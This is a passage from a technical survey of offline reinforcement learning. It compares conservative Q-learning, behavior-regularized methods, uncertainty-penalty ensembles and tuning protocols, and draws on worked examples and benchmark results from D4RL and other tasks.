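Also raising the Q-values of recorded actions makes the estimates less pessimistic but weakens the guarantee. The lower bound then applies only to the policy's value, which is the average of its Q-values weighted by how often it takes each action. A policy that chooses A and B equally often has a value of 0.60 based on the recorded averages, and CQL estimates it at 0.42. But CQL estimates A alone at 0.54, above its recorded average of 0.5. Kumar and colleagues accept such overestimates because policy training depends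 on the weighted average.

The second version, which also raises the values of recorded actions, did better in the paper's tests. On hopper data from a mediocre policy, it earned a return of 1,866, compared with 1,028 for the version that only lowers values. On data mixing mediocre and expert runs, the two were nearly equal (3,628 and 3,610). The solution above doesn't explain the difference, because raising the values of recorded actions adds the same amount, α, to the value of every action in a state and so can't change their order. The benefit probably comes from how neural networks generalize.

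Both guarantees hold only if α is large enough to outweigh the random error in the recorded averages, so the α the theorem requires falls as the record grows and approaches zero with unlimited data. Kumar and colleagues extended the result from tables to linear models and some neural networks, but not to deep networks in general.

The full algorithm also needs the policy to change slowly. Suppose that μ puts all its weight on whichever action currently looks best, and that the learner fully recalculates both values each round. If B looks best, the penalty results in values of 0.60 for A and −0.20 for B. A then looks best, so the next round results in 0.49 for A and 0.80 for B. B looks best again, and the learner would keep alternating between the two actions forever. To avoid this, Kumar and colleagues trained the policy at a tenth of the Q-network's learning rate.

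The bound was checked by subtracting each policy's actual return from the value the method predicted for it. A negative difference means the prediction was a safe underestimate.

| Hopper record | CQL | Lowering values only | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre and expert | −43 | −151 | 3.7 million | 24,050 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 15 million | 2,470 |
| Mediocre | −7 | −157 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |

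CQL's estimates stayed slightly below the true value, while the minimum of an ensemble overestimated it enormously. This was strong evidence against ensembles in 2020, but it applies only to small ones. An and colleagues later needed 200 to 500 networks for the hopper, so 20 were too few. The table also shows that CQL's caution on these robots doesn't come from the pair of Q-networks it inherits from soft actor-critic, since taking the lower of two estimates gave almost no protection.

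CQL's advantage over earlier methods was largest on datasets that mixed several policies. On walker data from a random policy and an expert, it scored 91.1, while the best earlier method scored 2.7. On data from a single policy, it roughly matched the best earlier method.

### How α is set in practice

In theory, α should shrink as data accumulate. For the simulated robots, Kumar and colleagues let the training process adjust α to keep the difference between the penalized actions' Q-values and the recorded actions' Q-values within a budget. α rises when the difference exceeds the budget and moves toward zero when it is below the budget. The budget was 10 for the locomotion tasks and 5 for robot hands and a kitchen robot.

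Training was sensitive to these settings. A budget of 2 sometimes drove α into the millions and Q-values down to about minus one million. On data from human demonstrations, a budget of 10 sometimes let Q-values climb past one million. Kumar and colleagues could detect both failures from the predicted Q-values, without running the policy. But the budget only limits a gap between Q-values and doesn't supply the missing count of the data supporting them.

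For Atari games, they set α by hand to 4.0 when using 1% of a large record and 1.0 when using 10%. Theory also calls for a smaller α with more data, though if α shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, the tenfold increase would have reduced it to about 1.3. But the same α applies to every state, whether it appears in the record once or ten thousand times.

An appendix to the paper gives a version that does count records. It lowers the value of an action with n records by α(μ − β)/n. With α = 1, the two-action example gives 0.54 for A and 0.30 for B at 10 records, as before, but 0.50 for A and 0.70 for B at 1,000. The learner switches to B at about 22 records. This penalty shrinks faster than the random error does, so α has to grow with the number of records to preserve the lower bound. The penalty is also an explicit uncertainty estimate, and Kumar and colleagues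 derived it only for tables, where counting is possible.

### Staying close to recorded actions

CQL can also be read as a penalty for departing from the behavior policy. Kumar and colleagues proved that its best policy maximizes the return estimated from the record minus a multiple of

sum over actions of π × (π/β − 1)

where π is the policy's probability for each action. The sum is 0 when the policy matches the record and grows as the policy favors rarer actions. In the two-action example with α = 0.1, the policy that maximizes this trade-off picks B 19% of the time, up from 10% in the record. The number of records again makes no difference.

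Other methods apply such a penalty directly. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, started from TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as joint movements, and added a term that rewards imitation. The result, TD3+BC (the letters stand for behavior cloning, meaning imitation of the recorded actions), trains the policy to maximize

λ × Q(state, policy's action) − (policy's action − recorded action)²

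Suppose the action is a single number, the recorded action is 0.2, and the Q-value rises by 1 for each unit increase in the action. The policy chooses 0.7 when λ = 1 and 0.3 when λ = 0.2. The method divides λ by the average size of the Q-values so that multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't weaken the imitation.

A squared-distance penalty can work poorly when good behavior comes in distinct forms. If half the recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the action with the smallest average squared distance from theirs is to drive straight at it. The penalty alone would push the policy toward that action, so avoiding the obstacle would depend on the Q-values.

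TD3+BC changes how the policy learns but leaves the Q-value targets as they were. ReBRAC, which Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also subtracts a squared distance inside the target:

target = reward + γ × (Q(next state, policy's next action) − penalty × (policy's next action − recorded next action)²)

A state now loses value if acting well from it would require actions outside the recorded data. A designer can set the strengths of the two penalties separately, keeping the Q-values cautious while giving the policy more freedom, or the reverse.

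Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), avoids evaluating unrecorded actions during training. Instead of looking for the best next action, it learns a separate value for each state from the recorded actions only. It penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which pushes the state's value above the recorded average and toward the best recorded action. In the two-action example, the ordinary average is 0.52. If underestimates cost nine times as much as overestimates, the state's value is 0.60. The training target is then

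target = reward + γ × value of the next state

so a wild guess about an unrecorded action can't enter it. Finally, IQL trains a policy to imitate the record, giving each action a weight that grows exponentially with its advantage over the state's value. With a strength of 10, the share of B rises from 10% to 45%.

IQL protects against actions with no data but not against actions with little data. If B's average came from one lucky trial out of ten, B's share would still be 45%.

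### Buckman's argument that a behavior penalty is a crude uncertainty penalty

In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) call a penalty for departing from the behavior policy "proximal", and put CQL in this family. They argue that all such penalties are inferior because they ignore the amount of data.

Their argument starts from a bound on how much a learner can lose by choosing the policy with the highest estimated value. The loss is at most the sum of two parts:

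- **Missing a good policy.** This part is small if the estimates don't undervalue at least one good policy by much.
- **Falling for a bad one.** This part equals the largest overestimate of any policy, so it is small only if the estimates overvalue no policy by much.

Suppose the best policy is worth 1.0 but is estimated at 0.9, while a bad policy is worth 0.2 but is estimated at 0.95. The learner picks the bad policy and loses 0.8, which is within the bound of 0.85, the sum of the 0.1 underestimate and the 0.75 overestimate. A learner can underestimate almost every policy and still choose well, but one large overestimate is enough to make it choose a bad policy.

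Now let the gap be how much worse a policy is than the best one, and let U be a limit on the error in its estimated value, which holds with high probability. Buckman and colleagues derived these bounds:

| Learner | Loss from missing a good policy | Loss from falling for a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| No pessimism | Smallest gap + U | Largest U |
| Uncertainty penalty of strength α | Smallest gap + (1 + α) × U | (1 − α) × largest U |
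| Proximal penalty of strength α | Smallest gap + U + α × departure penalty | Largest U − α × departure penalty |

Each entry takes the smallest or largest value over all policies. Suppose one good policy has a gap of 0.02 and an uncertainty U of 0.05, while the most uncertain policy has a U of 0.90. If no other policy gives a smaller sum, the bound without pessimism is 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.90 = 0.97. A full-strength uncertainty penalty removes the 0.90 and doubles the 0.05, so the bound becomes 0.02 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.12. With the penalty, the learner needs good data on one good policy rather than on every policy.

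A proximal penalty also controls the overestimates, but more data can't reduce the penalty. If the good policy differs enough from the behavior policy to incur a penalty of 0.40, its sum is at least 0.42 even when its U reaches zero. With an uncertainty penalty, the sum falls to 0.02. A proximal learner therefore isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, even with unlimited data. Buckman and colleagues also found that their version reduces to pure imitation once α reaches 1 − γ, which is only 0.01 when γ = 0.99.

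### Deriving the proximal penalty

The link between the two families takes three steps. It begins with an uncertainty penalty and makes it progressively cruder.

1. Split a policy's uncertainty into the behavior policy's uncertainty and the extra uncertainty that comes from choosing different actions.
2. Replace the uncertainty of each action with the largest value it could have. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so total discounted reward lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and no error can exceed that range. The extra uncertainty is then at most the distance between the two policies divided by (1 − γ)², added up over the states the policy visits.
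3. Drop the behavior policy's own uncertainty, which is the same whichever policy the learner considers.

Without an uncertainty estimate, a proximal penalty remains, equal to a constant times the policy's distance from the behavior policy. This distance is the share of probability that would have to move between actions to turn one policy into the other. In this sense, a proximal penalty is an uncertainty penalty that treats every action as completely unknown, however often it appears in the record.

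In the two-action example, moving probability from A to B gains 0.2 per unit and incurs a penalty of α per unit. There are no later steps, so γ is 0 and the constant is 1. The learner moves entirely to B if α is below 0.2 and copies the behavior policy if α is above 0.2. Adding more records doesn't change either result, whereas it would shrink a penalty based on counts.

Buckman and colleagues concluded that an uncertainty penalty is strictly better than a proximal penalty, because a designer can always replace the largest possible uncertainty with a tighter limit. The argument is sound if that limit holds with high probability, but they acknowledged that nobody knew how to compute such a limit for neural networks. They also regarded the ensembles in MOPO and similar methods as lacking a good theoretical basis. Their proof therefore doesn't show that subtracting an ensemble's disagreement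 is better than using a proximal penalty.

### The gridworld and MinAtar tests

Buckman and colleagues tested the theory in an 8-by-8 grid, where a learner could count how often each action appeared. The agent could move in four directions, but 20% of the time it moved in a random direction. One experiment fixed the record at 2,000 steps and varied the behavior policy from random to optimal. The other varied the record's length from one step to 200,000, using a behavior policy that acted randomly half the time.

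Over 1,000 trials, the trends matched the predictions. The uncertainty penalty did best overall and approached the optimal policy as the record grew. The proximal learner did somewhat better than imitation, but its performance still depended on how well imitation did. It didn't approach the optimum even when the record described the grid almost perfectly.

They also ran neural networks on four small video games from a collection called MinAtar, with 500,000 recorded steps per game. The proximal method was the only pessimistic one in this test, because they had no uncertainty estimate that they considered sound for neural networks. The direct evidence that uncertainty penalties are better therefore comes from the grid.

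In the MinAtar experiments, a learner without pessimism did well on varied data and badly on data from a near-optimal policy. A learner with a proximal penalty could copy a near-optimal policy and improved on weaker ones to some extent. In the game Freeway, however, the learner without pessimism was nearly optimal on moderately random data, while the proximal learner barely improved on imitation because the penalty kept it from using information in the data.

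Buckman and colleagues predicted that better uncertainty estimates for neural networks would make proximal methods, among which they counted CQL, obsolete. Researchers were still improving proximal methods three years later, as ReBRAC shows. Buckman and colleagues also rejected two obvious ways to set α. Tuning it by testing policies in the real environment breaks the rules of offline learning. Reducing it as the record grows requires some estimate of how quickly uncertainty falls, and a designer who has one could use it directly. CQL's Atari settings were a rough form of the second approach, in which a person chose a lower α for a larger record.

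### The case against neural uncertainty estimates

The main reply is that a poor uncertainty estimate may be worse than none. Three of MOPO's developers later argued this in *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), on the grounds that uncertainty estimates from deep networks are hard to get right and too unreliable to base caution on.

COMBO keeps MOPO's world model and its imagined experience but drops the uncertainty penalty on rewards. Instead, it uses a CQL-style loss that lowers Q-values for imagined states and actions and raises them for recorded ones. The world model's errors then matter less, because the loss has already lowered the values of imagined experience. COMBO earned higher returns than MOPO on both tasks that required behavior outside the recorded data, the jumping cheetah and the ant running at an angle.

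That comparison supports COMBO as a method more clearly than it supports the claim about uncertainty. The correlations Lu and colleagues measured show that uncertainty estimates contain a good deal of information about a world model's real errors. How inaccurate an estimate can be before it does harm depends on the rule that uses it.

*Dealing with the Unknown* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) introduces PessORL, which extends CQL's pessimism from unfamiliar actions to unfamiliar states. PessORL trains five world models and treats their disagreement as a sign that a state is unfamiliar. It then adds a loss term that lowers the values of unfamiliar states and raises the values of recorded ones, so the agent should prefer actions that lead back to familiar states. PessORL's average score was higher than CQL's on 22 of 24 datasets, although many of the differences were smaller than the variation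 between runs. On hopper data from a mediocre policy, PessORL scored 76.4 and CQL scored 63.0.

In the ablation, Li and colleagues kept the CQL loss, removed the extra term and subtracted an uncertainty estimate from the learned Q-values before improving the policy. They tried two uncertainty measures, the world models' disagreement and an approximate count of how often similar states and actions appeared in the data. On two datasets, with three runs each, both variants scored below PessORL and below plain CQL, which has no explicit uncertainty estimate.

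The PessORL paper attributes this to subtraction requiring an accurate uncertainty estimate. An error in the estimate directly changes the value that the policy maximizes, and the multiplier has to be right as well. In PessORL, the estimate only influences which states' values the loss lowers, and the loss concentrates on states with high values.

PessORL belongs to the mixed class because it computes an uncertainty estimate during training, so the ablation doesn't show that built-in pessimism works better than uncertainty estimates. Another variant, in which Li and colleagues replaced that estimate with a uniform distribution over states, also scored below plain CQL. The same kind of estimate therefore helped when it directed the training loss and hurt when the learner subtracted it.

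### Deep-SPIBB: uncertainty as a limit on change

Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a different rule for using an imperfect estimate. They first wrote out the uncertainty function that CQL implies:

u(state, action) = π/β − 1

This is the factor from the one-step solution, with the current policy π in place of μ. Unlike an ordinary uncertainty estimate, it changes whenever the policy changes, even though the data stay the same. It also depends only on probabilities within a state, so it does not indicate whether the state itself is familiar.

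Their method, deep-SPIBB, extends an earlier family of algorithms called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping. It doesn't subtract uncertainty from any value. It picks the policy with the highest estimated value among those that satisfy

sum over actions of u(state, action) × |π − β| ≤ ε

The policy can move far from the behavior policy on well-measured actions but only slightly on uncertain ones, and ε sets the total allowance. If we use 1/√n for the uncertainty and set ε to 0.3, the two-action example gives:

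| Size of the record | Uncertainty of A | Uncertainty of B | Largest allowed share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 100% |

At about 160 records, the limit no longer restricts the learner, so it can choose B every time. CQL with a fixed α never makes this transition.

The rule also fails more safely than subtracting a penalty. With ε = 0, deep-SPIBB copies the behavior policy, however bad its uncertainty estimate is. With a subtracted penalty, raising the multiplier eventually makes rewards irrelevant, and the policy picks whatever has the lowest estimated uncertainty. If that estimate is wrongly low somewhere, no multiplier is safe, because a larger one pushes the policy toward the error and a smaller one exposes it to inflated Q-values.

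For tasks with too many states to count, Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained an ensemble of five networks to predict random targets. The networks predict poorly on unfamiliar states, so their error measures uncertainty about the state. Dividing it by the square root of the action's estimated share of the record gives an uncertainty for the action. With exact counts, this method would reproduce 1/√n.

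The experiments compared deep-SPIBB with CQL, with a method that subtracts the same uncertainty estimate, and with BCQ, which allows only actions that are common enough in the data. They used two simple games, Cartpole (balancing a pole) and Catch, with five kinds of data for each game and ten datasets of each kind.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard deep-SPIBB against subtraction | Better on 9 of 10 kinds of data |
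| Generalized deep-SPIBB against subtraction | Better on all 10 |
| Generalized deep-SPIBB against every method | Best on 9 of 10 |

The generalized version uses one ε during training and another when the policy runs. A small ε in training keeps doubtful values from spreading to earlier steps, and a larger one afterward lets the policy use what it has learned.

Deep-SPIBB's advantage over CQL depended on how easy it was to estimate uncertainty. In Cartpole, where a few numbers describe the state, deep-SPIBB did much better than CQL and BCQ. In Catch, where the state is an image, it only matched them. On Atari games with 1% of the usual data, it scored two to four times as high as imitation and about the same as CQL. Subtracting the same uncertainty estimate never matched imitation. Each method's score was the best of four settings, chosen by running the policies in the game, so these results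 don't show how well a designer could choose the setting from the recorded data alone.

A further test on one Atari game, Seaquest, weakens the case that deep-SPIBB's Atari results came from its uncertainty estimate. Brandfonbrener and colleagues removed the ensemble and kept only the estimate of each action's share of the record. This version did better than an ensemble trained to judge states and actions together, but not as well as the full method. They suggest that uncertainty about states may matter little in this game, or that their estimate of it was too poor to help much.

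## Which route has worked better in offline reinforcement learning?

Neither route has consistently led. In 2021, ensembles clearly outscored conservative Q-learning (CQL) on simulated robots. Methods with built-in pessimism have since caught up on those tasks. Two methods that rely mainly on built-in pessimism did best in a 2025 study that limited how much each method could be tuned.

Most of these comparisons use D4RL, the public collection that includes the antmazes. D4RL rescales a policy's return so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert trained by ordinary trial and error scores 100:

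score = 100 × (policy's return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

If the random policy earns 20 and the expert earns 3,220, a policy that earns 1,620 scores 50. A policy can score above 100 because the expert isn't perfect.

The locomotion tasks use a simulated cheetah, hopper and two-legged walker, each with six datasets. "Random" and "expert" data come from the two policies that define the scale, and "medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as the expert. "Medium-expert" data mix the medium and expert data. "Medium-replay" and "full-replay" data contain what an agent did while learning, up to the medium level and the expert level respectively.

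### Ensembles against CQL in 2021

An and colleagues ran CQL and their two ensemble methods on all 18 datasets. CQL averaged 73.7, SAC-N 84.5 and EDAC 85.2. Imitation averaged 49.9, and soft actor-critic with its usual two networks averaged only 16.2. Averaging their scores over the three robots shows where the difference arose:

| Data | Imitation | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.4 | 14.0 | 27.0 | 23.4 |
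| Medium | 56.1 | 62.8 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Medium-replay | 24.8 | 69.5 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| Full-replay | 50.5 | 91.0 | 94.0 | 96.6 |
| Medium-expert | 62.7 | 100.3 | 111.3 | 110.6 |
| Expert | 102.7 | 104.4 | 107.6 | 110.7 |

The ensembles gained most on medium data and little on expert data. This fits Buckman's theory, since penalizing departures from the recorded behavior does the most harm when that behavior is mediocre.

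An and colleagues also measured how far each policy's actions were from the recorded ones, using 500,000 samples from each medium dataset. SAC-N and EDAC chose actions at a wider range of distances than CQL did. Because they also scored higher, this suggests that CQL was over-cautious on these datasets and avoided unrecorded actions that would have worked.

Adding networks to CQL didn't close the gap. On medium hopper data, its score fell from 61.9 with two networks to 43.7 with 100. Combining CQL's penalty with the networks' disagreement made the policy worse, so the ensembles' advantage depended on replacing the penalty with that disagreement, not only on having more networks.

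The main drawback of large ensembles was memory use. SAC-N with 500 networks on the hopper needed 5.1 GB, compared with 1.4 GB for CQL, but it took only slightly longer per 1,000 training steps (44 seconds against 38) because the networks ran in parallel. EDAC needed at most 50 networks on the hopper, which took 1.8 GB and 31 seconds, making it faster than CQL. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2024) reduced the computing resources needed to nearly those of one network by giving all members a shared set of weights and small individual adjustments. This design resembles the batch ensemble that failed at most settings in Ghasemipour's antmaze tests, so the saving may not carry over to harder tasks.

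An ensemble failed most clearly on a very small dataset. In "pen-human", a robot hand must learn to align a pen from 25 human demonstrations, or about 5,000 steps. SAC-N scored 9.5, worse than imitation (25.8), while CQL scored 35.2 and EDAC 52.1. CQL's developers had reported 55.8 on this task, a figure that An and colleagues couldn't reproduce, so EDAC's lead over CQL here is doubtful. EDAC also needed a weight of 1,000 on its gradient penalty, compared with 5 or less on the locomotion tasks. An ensemble can work with little data, but settings from larger datasets may not.

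### Hidden tuning

Developers have to choose settings such as that weight of 1,000. In most offline RL research, they train policies with many settings, run each policy in the simulator and report the best result. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, object that this is trial and error, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. Researchers also differ in how many settings they try and seldom report how many test runs they used.

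Suppose method A scores 70 at every setting, while method B scores 100 at one setting in five and 40 at the others. With unlimited tuning, B beats A by 100 to 70. A designer who has to pick a setting blindly gets 70 from A and an average of 52 from B. Only the second comparison applies when every trial is dangerous.

EDAC's performance can depend greatly on the weight of its gradient penalty. An and colleagues tried five weights on the six hopper datasets, using 50 networks throughout. The average score was 48 with a weight of 0, 89 with a weight of 1 and 71 with a weight of 5. Choosing a weight separately for each dataset raised the average only to 93, so most of the benefit came from finding one reasonable weight. Random data were the exception, where the score fell from 25.3 without the penalty to 6.7 with a weight of 1.

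Jackson and colleagues designed a protocol that counts the test runs. They define a method as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each setting, so developers can't change the range from task to task. The protocol works as follows:

1. Draw 20 settings at random from the method's range, train a policy with each, and record the returns of many test episodes per policy.
2. Pick eight of the 20 policies at random, and simulate a designer who tests them one episode at a time. A standard algorithm chooses which policy to test next, based on the returns so far.
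3. After each episode, select the policy with the best estimated return and record its true average score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 500 times and average the results.

The result is a curve that shows the expected score for each tuning budget, where the budget is the number of test episodes. Published scores correspond to the far end of the curve, where the designer can run unlimited tests.

They compared ten methods on nine datasets, covering locomotion, the robot hand, a kitchen robot and two kinds of maze. ReBRAC had the highest score at one or more budgets on five datasets, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) did on four. No method did well on all nine datasets.

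ReBRAC and IQL get most of their caution from staying close to recorded actions, so this result favors built-in pessimism. But ReBRAC also takes the minimum of two Q-networks, a rough explicit estimate of uncertainty, so the test doesn't fully separate the two routes. The minimum probably contributes little, since it gave almost no protection in Kumar's hopper tests.

Jackson and colleagues then replaced ReBRAC's imitation term with IQL's version, which gives more weight to recorded actions that turned out well. The hybrid beat ReBRAC at every budget on six of the nine datasets and beat IQL on seven. This suggests built-in pessimism could still be improved.

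Outside locomotion, the three methods that learn a world model never ranked higher than sixth of ten and never beat imitation. Two of them use explicit uncertainty estimates: MOPO, and MOReL, which ends an imagined run when its world models disagree strongly. The third, COMBO, uses CQL's penalty and so counts as built-in pessimism. Their shared failure therefore doesn't show which route works better. It more likely reflects how their developers tuned and tested them, since the original papers covered only locomotion. The policy-training step was also part of the problem. When Jackson and colleagues combined MOPO's world model with ReBRAC's way of training a policy, the result beat the older world-model methods on six datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three.

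The optimizer's curse also affects tuning. On medium hopper data, some ReBRAC policies had a lower average return than others but a higher return in their best episode. A designer who has tested each policy only once may choose one of these lower-average policies because of a lucky run. The expected score of the chosen policy can therefore fall for a while as the designer tests more policies.

Even the same algorithm can give very different results in different hands. An and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues both ran CQL, SAC-N and EDAC on 15 of the locomotion datasets, with these averages:

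| Method | An and colleagues | Jackson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 70.2 | 42.2 |
| SAC-N | 82.5 | 69.9 |
| EDAC | 82.9 | 61.7 |
| IQL | – | 69.9 |
| ReBRAC | – | 77.4 |

Much of EDAC's drop comes from two expert datasets. Its score fell from 106.8 in one study to 2.3 in the other on expert cheetah data, and from 110.1 to 4.9 on expert hopper data. The ensembles outscored CQL in both studies, but scores differed about as much between the studies as between the methods.

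### Buckman's prediction

Buckman and colleagues predicted that methods that stay close to the recorded data would become obsolete as uncertainty estimates improved. That has not happened so far. An and colleagues' results looked like early confirmation, but ReBRAC and IQL, the strongest methods in the 2025 comparison, both stay close to the data.

The theory may still be right, because its proof requires a reliable limit on error and an ensemble's disagreement isn't one. Buckman and colleagues also expected uncertainty penalties to do especially well when the data contain a few expert runs mixed with a large amount of random behavior. The random data make an imitator perform worse, while a learner that tracks uncertainty should do about as well as it would with the expert runs alone. None of D4RL's standard locomotion datasets has this mix, so they don't test the case where the theory predicts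 the largest advantage.

### Penalties that adapt to the data

Recent work on both routes tries to avoid applying the same penalty everywhere. *Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that multiplies an ensemble's disagreement by a penalty strength adjusted during training. The method also estimates how common each action is, so that the extra penalty for unfamiliar actions doesn't fall on well-recorded ones. It averaged 84.5 on the 15 locomotion datasets, compared with 75.0 for the earlier ensemble method PBRL and 66.7 for CQL.

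Built-in pessimism has improved by about as much. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep CQL's penalty but change the training target. CQL's target relies entirely on the Q-network's guess about the policy's next action. Theirs also uses what happened next in the record, up to five steps ahead:

target = reward + γ × ((1 − λ) × guessed value + λ × value of the recorded continuation)

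Suppose the network estimates that the policy's next action is worth 10, while the recorded continuation is worth 6. With λ = 0.5, the target uses their average, 8. An inflated estimate distorts the target less, so the learner needs a smaller penalty. In Kim and Oh's tests on the walker, the method was less sensitive than CQL to the penalty's strength α. They warn that it may do worse on low-quality data, where the recorded continuation is a poor estimate of what a better policy could achieve.

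Kim and Oh's method scored a total of 1,252 on the 15 locomotion datasets, compared with 1,010 for CQL and 1,194 for the best of the other methods in their comparison. They included no large ensembles, but An and colleagues' scores for EDAC on the same tasks add up to 1,243. The averages per dataset are 83.5 for Kim and Oh's method, 82.9 for EDAC and 84.5 for Wang and colleagues' method. These figures come from separate studies with their own code and tuning, so differences this small mean little, and the two routes are now about even on locomotion.

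Ensembles still do better on the antmaze tasks. Kim and Oh's method scored a total of 398 on six of them, ahead of IQL (378) and CQL (304). In Ghasemipour's tests, the ensemble method MSG used 64 networks to score 502 on the same six tasks, and scored 446 with four networks. MSG's lead isn't due only to its uncertainty estimate, since most of its settings also included a CQL-style penalty.

### Better use of an ensemble

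*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) addresses a weakness in SAC-N, which takes the lowest estimate from its networks separately for each action. Suppose one network values action A at 1 and action B at 0, and another values them the other way around. A policy that picks each action half the time is worth 0.5 according to both networks. SAC-N values it at 0 because it combines the lowest estimate for A with the lowest estimate for B, a combination that neither network predicts.

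Their method instead considers a set of plausible combinations of Q-values and uses the one that is worst for the current policy. The version that did best in most tests with little data draws an ellipsoid around 90% of the ensemble's predictions, which keeps a few extreme networks from dominating. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a reference policy scores 100, the results were:

| Task and amount of data | SAC-N | Ellipsoid |
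|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 10 records per state | 47 | 60 |
| RiverSwim, 1,000 records per state | 99 | 100 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 steps | 69 | 97 |
| LunarLander, 10,000 steps | 93 | 101 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 steps | 98 | 104 |

RiverSwim is a small task with a countable number of states, and in LunarLander the agent lands a simulated spacecraft. The ellipsoid helped most when data were scarce, the same condition under which SAC-N had failed on the pen task. A version that replaces the ensemble with a single network also scored 97 on the smallest LunarLander dataset. Chenreddy and Delage did not test on D4RL, so their results show that SAC-N can be improved but not that the improved method beats ReBRAC or IQL.

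Another approach is to calibrate the ensemble's disagreement, since a standard deviation of 0.5 may be large on one task and negligible on another. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) sets aside part of the data and measures how far the value estimates miss their targets there. It then chooses a threshold that most of these errors fall below, a technique called conformal calibration, and divides the disagreement by that threshold. If the threshold is 4, a disagreement of 2 becomes 0.5 and a disagreement of 8 becomes 2. UNIQ then runs IQL with more caution in states where the result is above 1 and less where it is below 1.

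The calibration guarantees only that the threshold covers most errors on data like the held-out part of the record. It puts the disagreement on a common scale, but it can't establish whether the disagreement accurately reflects the error in an unfamiliar state. On nine locomotion datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2, ahead of CQL (78.3), IQL (81.6) and SAC-N (83.5) but behind ReBRAC (89.7) and EDAC (92.9). The other methods' scores come from earlier publications.

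UNIQ's reported gain on the medium-replay hopper dataset is uncertain. The paper gives an average score of 101.6 over three runs, but a score of 59.3 for the first run. The other two runs would have to average about 123, which is higher than any score in the comparison.

### Setting the strength of caution without trials

Every method in this comparison has at least one setting that controls how cautious it is, such as α in CQL, the imitation weights in ReBRAC or the number of networks in SAC-N. Calibration doesn't remove the need to choose such a setting. UNIQ still subtracts a multiple κ of the disagreement from its value estimates, and Upadhyay chose κ separately for each task using the held-out data. Raising κ from 0 to 1 on every task lowered the score from 82.5 to 77.4 on medium walker data and from 58.1 to 13.7 on medium-replay hopper data. A designer who can't run the policy can't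 directly tell whether the drop will be small or large.

*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that fixes the pessimism multiplier in advance, at 1 for every test environment. This follows the rules of offline learning but gives up any benefit from adapting the multiplier to the data.

Another way to choose a policy's settings is to compare the values that the trained Q-networks predict. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) applies offline RL to holding buses at stops so that they stay evenly spaced. The researchers trained policies with many different settings on the same historical data and ranked them by the average value that their Q-networks predicted at the end of training. The rank correlation with the policies' performance was 0.67, so the predictions were a useful but imperfect guide.

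Ranking policies by predicted value is risky because a setting with too little caution produces inflated values and can rank first. On the hopper, for example, this method would have ranked the minimum of two networks above CQL because its estimates were hugely inflated. The predictions in the bus study were too pessimistic, which probably made the ranking safer.

The best level of pessimism can also depend on facts that aren't in the data, such as what the later task will be. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test in which researchers chose an optimistic and a pessimistic policy before they knew the later task, then trained both on that task for another 100,000 steps. In all four comparisons, the pessimistic policy did better when the task stayed the same, and the optimistic one did better when the task was new.

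## What does caution cost an agent that could explore or ask for help?

Most offline RL benchmarks test a policy that doesn't change after training. In real use, an agent sees the results of its actions and may be able to ask someone for help. A penalty on unfamiliar actions can then make it miss rewards it could have earned by trying those actions or asking about them.

### One recorded arm and one unknown arm

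*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-armed slot machine to isolate what an agent loses by being cautious. The first arm pays 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, and the recorded data contain only pulls of this arm. The agent then plays 100 rounds on a machine whose second arm may be better or worse than the first.

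An ensemble of reward models trained on the record gave predictions that varied about ten times as much for the second arm as for the first. A conservative agent subtracts λ times the standard deviation of the predictions from each arm's average prediction. Suppose the averages are 0.5 and 0.6, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.20. With λ = 1, the arms score 0.48 and 0.40, so the agent pulls the first arm. It learns nothing about the second arm from that pull, so it makes the same choice in all 100 rounds, even if the second arm would have given a reward every time. The same happens with any λ above about 0.56.

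The alternative agent has no penalty. It trains on many possible machines, with reward models drawn from the ensemble, without being told which one it is playing. It remembers its results within a game, so it learns to try the second arm for a while and then commit to one arm. Ni and colleagues found that this agent earned clearly more than the conservative one when the second arm was better. When the second arm was worse, it earned slightly less because it spent rounds exploring.

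A simple strategy shows why the gamble is so lopsided. Suppose an agent pulls the second arm ten times, keeps it if it pays more than five times, and otherwise returns to the first arm. The expected totals over 100 rounds are:

| True payoff rate of the second arm | Always pull the first arm | Test, then commit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 79 |

The loss is limited to the test and a small chance of a wrong decision afterward, while the gain continues for the rest of the game. With only one round to play, the test would have no value, because the agent couldn't use what it learned.

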